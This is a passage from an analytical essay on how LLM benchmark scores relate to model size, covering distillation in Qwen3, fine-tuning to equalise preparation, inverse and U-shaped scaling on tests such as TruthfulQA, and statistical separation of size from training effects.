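| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 90.9 |

Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap to the 32B model in mathematics and programming, 60 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 42 percent on MMLU-Redux. It took a tenth of the computing time. A small model can evidently learn a larger model's reasoning more easily than its knowledge, although the choice of training problems must account for some of the difference.

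### Distillation and the finance curves

In the finance series, the 8B and 14B models were distilled from larger Qwen3 models. The 32B model may have been a teacher for both, but the report doesn't specify which teacher trained which student. Distillation could narrow the score gap between the 8B and 14B models, because both were trained to imitate the same teachers. It could also narrow the gap between the 14B and 32B models on any skill the 14B model had fully learned.

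Neither model in the last step, from 32B to 235B, is a student, but two other differences could affect the score gain in opposite ways. The number of active parameters falls from 32 to 22 billion, which could make the gain smaller. But the Qwen team found that its mixture-of-experts base models matched dense ones with about five times as many active parameters, so the 235B model might match a dense model with about 110 billion parameters. The later update to the 235B model could make the gain larger, since it scored 13 points higher than the original on AIMultiple's finance test.

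The published scores give a rough idea of how much post-training narrowed the family. Three knowledge tests appear in the results for both the base models and the finished ones: MMLU-Redux, MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) and INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages). These are the gains in log-odds from 8B to the original 235B model:

| | Base models | Finished models, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
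| MMLU-Redux | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| MMMLU | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| INCLUDE | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The gains shrank by 12 to 23 percent. These figures are approximate because prompts differed between the two sets of results and the finished models answered only a tenth of the questions on the last two tests. But in the finance study, the gain on the exam-like tests was six times the gain on the public ones, and a general reduction of this size can't explain that difference.

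Distillation could explain more of the results if it had made the models equally good at reading reports and calculating but left them unequal in professional knowledge. The experiment on the 8B model makes this plausible. That effect would also explain why larger Qwen3 models might know more finance but be no better at reading financial reports.

However, this explanation fits the individual steps poorly. The public scores clearly rise only between the two students, and they stay flat from 32B to 235B, where neither model is a student. On Trading_derivatives, which Stanishevskii and colleagues describe as one of their most calculation-intensive tests, the 14B student scored 9 points below the 32B model. That gap should have been small if distillation had made the models about equally good at calculating. Distillation may have flattened the public step from 14B to 32B, but it is unlikely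 to be the main reason for the contrast.

### Cleaner size series

Qwen3's dense base models would make a better series, because they share their pretraining data and come before distillation. Their designs differ somewhat (the 32B model has 64 layers and the 14B model has 40), but using them removes the largest known difference in training. On 12 of the 15 benchmarks in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, their scores rise at all five steps from 0.6B to 32B. The exceptions are tiny falls on one mathematics and one programming benchmark, and a fall from 44.4 to 39.9 percent on GPQA between 8B and 14B. The GPQA percentages are consistent with a 198-question test, on which that fall would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

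Base models are not always free of distillation, as *XQDT* reports of Gemma 3.

Distillation did not change the size order of the finished Qwen3 models much either. With reasoning on, the dense models' scores rose with each increase in size on 17 of the 22 tests that have results for all six sizes, about the same proportion as for the base models. The distilled 14B model beat the 32B model on four of the 22, but never by more than 2 points.

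The original 235B model broke the order much more clearly. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, the scores with reasoning were:

| 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81.0 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 80.3 |

The last fall is more than seven standard errors by Wang's rule. The Qwen team doesn't explain it. The limit of 32,768 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the 235B model's reasoning, as a limit apparently did to the updated version on *Soohak*, or the model may really be worse at these puzzles. The same puzzles separate the smaller models well, so this one step isn't enough to conclude that ZebraLogic can't measure reasoning.

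### Equal preparation within a family

Models in one family may also be unequally prepared for a test. Zhang and colleagues removed this difference by fine-tuning their 61 models identically, and the average Kendall's τ between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models, so agreement rose from 76 to 88 percent of pairs.

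The researchers fine-tuned each model for each benchmark on up to 50,000 examples for five passes, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks after fine-tuning. Chance error in the scores explains little of the original disagreement, because agreement before fine-tuning was still only 0.58 when they counted models as tied unless their scores differed significantly.

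They also calculated the agreement within single families:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Yi | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Only the Pythia group is a pure size series. The other groups mix model generations, and mix base models with instruction-tuned ones. Pythia also shows the most striking change after fine-tuning. Before it, two benchmarks ranked about 62 percent of Pythia model pairs in the same order on average, not far above the 50 percent expected from unrelated rankings. After fine-tuning, the average was 94 percent.

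All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so none was trained on more test-like material than the others. Too little training on such material can therefore hide differences between sizes even when every size has the same training data. A flat or irregular curve from a series of base models may reflect the test's format more than the models' abilities.

The Yi models all have 6 or 9 billion parameters and used similar amounts of training compute. Fine-tuning barely increased the agreement between their rankings, which suggests that it doesn't impose an order on models that differ little. Agreement was also low among models from different families with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rising from 0.19 to 0.28. Much of the agreement across all 61 models must therefore come from differences in size and compute.

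Zhang and colleagues then combined the 24 scores using principal component analysis. After fine-tuning, the first component explained 86 percent of the variation between models, up from 70 percent before. Their ranking of models by this component contains 17 series that share a generation and a stage of training, and the models within every series are in exact order of size. These series include the eight Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and five sizes each of Qwen2.5's base and instruction-tuned models. This strongly supports the premise that larger models in a family are more capable, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Size is a much poorer guide to capability between families. For example, Pythia-12B ranks below Google's Gemma-2B.

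The evidence has two weaknesses. The first component measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, meaning what it can do after fine-tuning for the task, but users usually get the model without that fine-tuning. The choice of benchmarks may also have inflated the agreement between them. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, and a sixth, PAWS, because its ranking of the models conflicted with those of nearly all the others. They attribute the PAWS result to an unusual prompt, which is reasonable, but dropping benchmarks that disagree with the rest raises the average agreement.

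Including five solved examples in the prompt is a simpler way to prepare a model, and it raised agreement from 0.52 to 0.61 without any fine-tuning. The finance study gave its models no solved examples, so adding some would be an easy way to check whether its curves depend on the models' familiarity with the format.

Full fine-tuning would be harder to apply there because the specialised tests, unlike FinQA and ConvFinQA, don't come with training questions. Wang and Heckel's method needs no training set because it trains each model on the majority vote among its own answers. It brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another test of mathematical word problems, much closer together. Researchers could apply it in the same way to the public and specialised finance tests.

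### Scores that fall with size

Even with equal preparation, some scores fall as models grow. The best-known example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The true answer is that it breaks, and a common false one is that you get seven years of bad luck. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 percent less truthful than a 125-million-parameter model from the same series.

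Lin and colleagues attribute this to imitation. The training text contains the superstition many times, and a larger model learns to reproduce the text more accurately. To test whether the form of the questions caused the result, they changed a few words in each one to make an ordinary trivia question. Larger models did better on these, so they could handle questions of that form.

Some of the small models' lead came from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, even if it said nothing useful. Larger models gave more informative answers. Lin and colleagues had also removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But they had not used GPT-J to select questions, and scores in its series also fell as the models got larger.

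The Inverse Scaling Prize then offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe 11 winning tasks and suggest four causes:

- **Memorised text.** Asked to end a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder".
- **Imitated errors.** Larger models more often rejected a valid argument of a kind that people also tend to get wrong: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog, so he has no pet.
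- **An easier task inside the real one.** When a question contained "not", larger models often answered it as though the word were missing.
- **Misleading examples.** The prompt showed several bets in which the good bets happened to win and the bad ones to lose. Larger models then judged new bets by their outcome, not by whether they had been worth taking.

### U-shaped curves

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) repeated the 11 tasks with larger models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. The largest, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original study. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, fell throughout on four, and rose on one.

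An easier task inside the real one can produce this shape. Suppose a yes-or-no question contains an easier question with the opposite answer. Let t be the chance that a model solves the real question, and d the chance that, if it doesn't, it answers the easier one instead. Otherwise it guesses. Its expected score is

score = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

These are invented figures for four sizes:

| | Solves the real question (t) | Otherwise answers the easier one (d) | Score |
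|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 80% | 19% |
| Large | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Very large | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The ability to solve the real question improves with each increase in size, but the score falls before it rises. Testing only the small and medium models would suggest that increasing size hurts performance. Testing only the small and large models would give a flat curve, even though the small model guesses every answer and the large one can solve half of the questions. Neither a ceiling nor a shortage of questions would explain that flat curve.

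Later models have reversed several of these results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 100 percent on the task about bets, where earlier models had done worse as they got larger. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama 2* that the share of *TruthfulQA* answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 33 percent for the 7-billion-parameter base model to 50 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached 57 percent, so tuning raised the score more than a tenfold increase in parameters did.

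The Qwen3 results also show how strongly current training methods affect this kind of behaviour. The Qwen team privately tests whether a model notices that a question rests on a false premise. The 32B model scored 50.4 percent after its reasoning training, and the same 32B model scored 68.1 percent after the last two stages of post-training.

Declines like these can still occur, despite the reversals of the old results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which recent models did worse the longer they reasoned. For example, irrelevant details in simple counting questions distracted Claude models more the longer they reasoned. The study varied reasoning length, not model size, but a size comparison with reasoning turned on could show the same effect if larger models reason for longer.

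### Falling curves as findings

Researchers who discarded every benchmark on which larger models score lower would have discarded *TruthfulQA* in 2021 but kept it in 2023, when larger Llama 2 models scored higher. The questions were the same, but the models had changed, and perhaps so had the way of counting uninformative answers. The falling scores in 2021 were a real and important finding because they showed that building larger models by the methods of the time made them repeat more falsehoods.

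Automatic filters have the same problem. The Benchmark² filter would tend to remove the very questions that revealed this behaviour.

The size check works better for tests of what a model can do than for tests of what it tends to do. A larger model may be better at identifying a superstition as false and still be more likely to repeat it. There is no good reason to assume the larger model should score higher on tests of truthfulness, bias or resistance to misleading prompts.

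If scores fall as models get larger, the decline still needs an explanation, because a faulty answer key or a token limit can also cause one. Lin and colleagues set a good example with their control questions, which kept the form of the test but removed the supposed cause of the decline. The decline disappeared on these questions, whereas a faulty scoring rule or a difficulty with the format would probably have affected them as well.

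### Separating size from training statistically

Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of size and training in results from models that they didn't train. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks. They assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on a general ability g, shared by all six benchmarks, and an ability s that is specific to the question's own benchmark:

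P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₀g + a₁s − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a₀ and a₁ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. They then estimated how g and each s vary with the logarithm of the parameter count, allowing for the type of tuning and who submitted the model. Allowing for the submitter matters because many entries are slightly altered copies of the same few models, and treating them as independent would make the results look too precise.

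The table shows how much each ability changes, in the model's own units, for a tenfold increase in parameters. *Reliability* is β²/(β² + τ²), where β is the estimated effect and τ² is its variance across repeated analyses. A value below 0.5 means that the estimate's standard deviation across those analyses is larger than the size of the effect.

| | Effect of ten times the parameters | Reliability |
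|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH (hardest problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BBH (varied hard tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Size has a large and stable effect on general ability. Of the specific abilities, only the one for MMLU-Pro clearly grows with size, which makes sense for a test that requires a lot of knowledge. Hardy and colleagues write that the MuSR ability falls slightly with size, but their table shows a small rise with almost no reliability, so there is no good evidence that it changes.

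A benchmark's scores can therefore rise with model size even if the skill it is named after doesn't improve. GPQA scores, for instance, may rise almost entirely because larger models have more general ability. This is another reason rising scores are weak evidence that a benchmark measures the intended skill.

On IFEval, training can matter much more than size. Instruction tuning, or running the model with its chat format, raised the IFEval ability by 1.82, with a reliability of 0.99, while size had almost no effect beyond its effect on general ability. Qwen3 shows a similar pattern. The 32B model's IFEval score rose from 73.0 to 85.0 percent over its last two stages of post-training. Among the finished models, the 4B and 32B differed by only 3 points, and the original 235B scored slightly lower than the 32B. A flat IFEval curve within a family may therefore mean only that the developer tuned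 every size equally well.

When Hardy and colleagues analysed ordinary benchmark scores instead of the estimated abilities, the reliability of the size effect fell from 0.97 to 0.53. The effect of size varied most between benchmarks and second most between submitters. After correction for these influences, only one model from the leaderboard's original top 1 percent stayed there, although about 90 percent of those models remained in the top 10 percent.

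Their estimates also apply to the largest model in the finance series, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. At equal parameter counts, mixture-of-experts models scored 0.84 lower on general ability than other models. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.05, so this gap is equivalent to having about 6.3 times fewer parameters (10^(0.84/1.05)). By that estimate, the 235-billion-parameter model would be about as capable as a dense model with 37 billion, almost level with Qwen3-32B.

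The Qwen team's comparison suggested 110 billion parameters. I trust that figure more because it comes from models with the same pretraining data, while the leaderboard includes many older models and amateur combinations of existing ones. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the largest model's place on the size axis is, even before accounting for its later update.

The statistical approach also does not fully separate the effects of size and training, because it has no measure of the amount or quality of each model's training text. The submitter's identity partly stands in for these, but it also reflects documentation and whether the model is still available. Companies that can afford to train very large models can usually afford better data too, so the regression may attribute some of that data's benefit to size. DataDecide's controlled design avoids this problem, but only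 up to 1 billion parameters.
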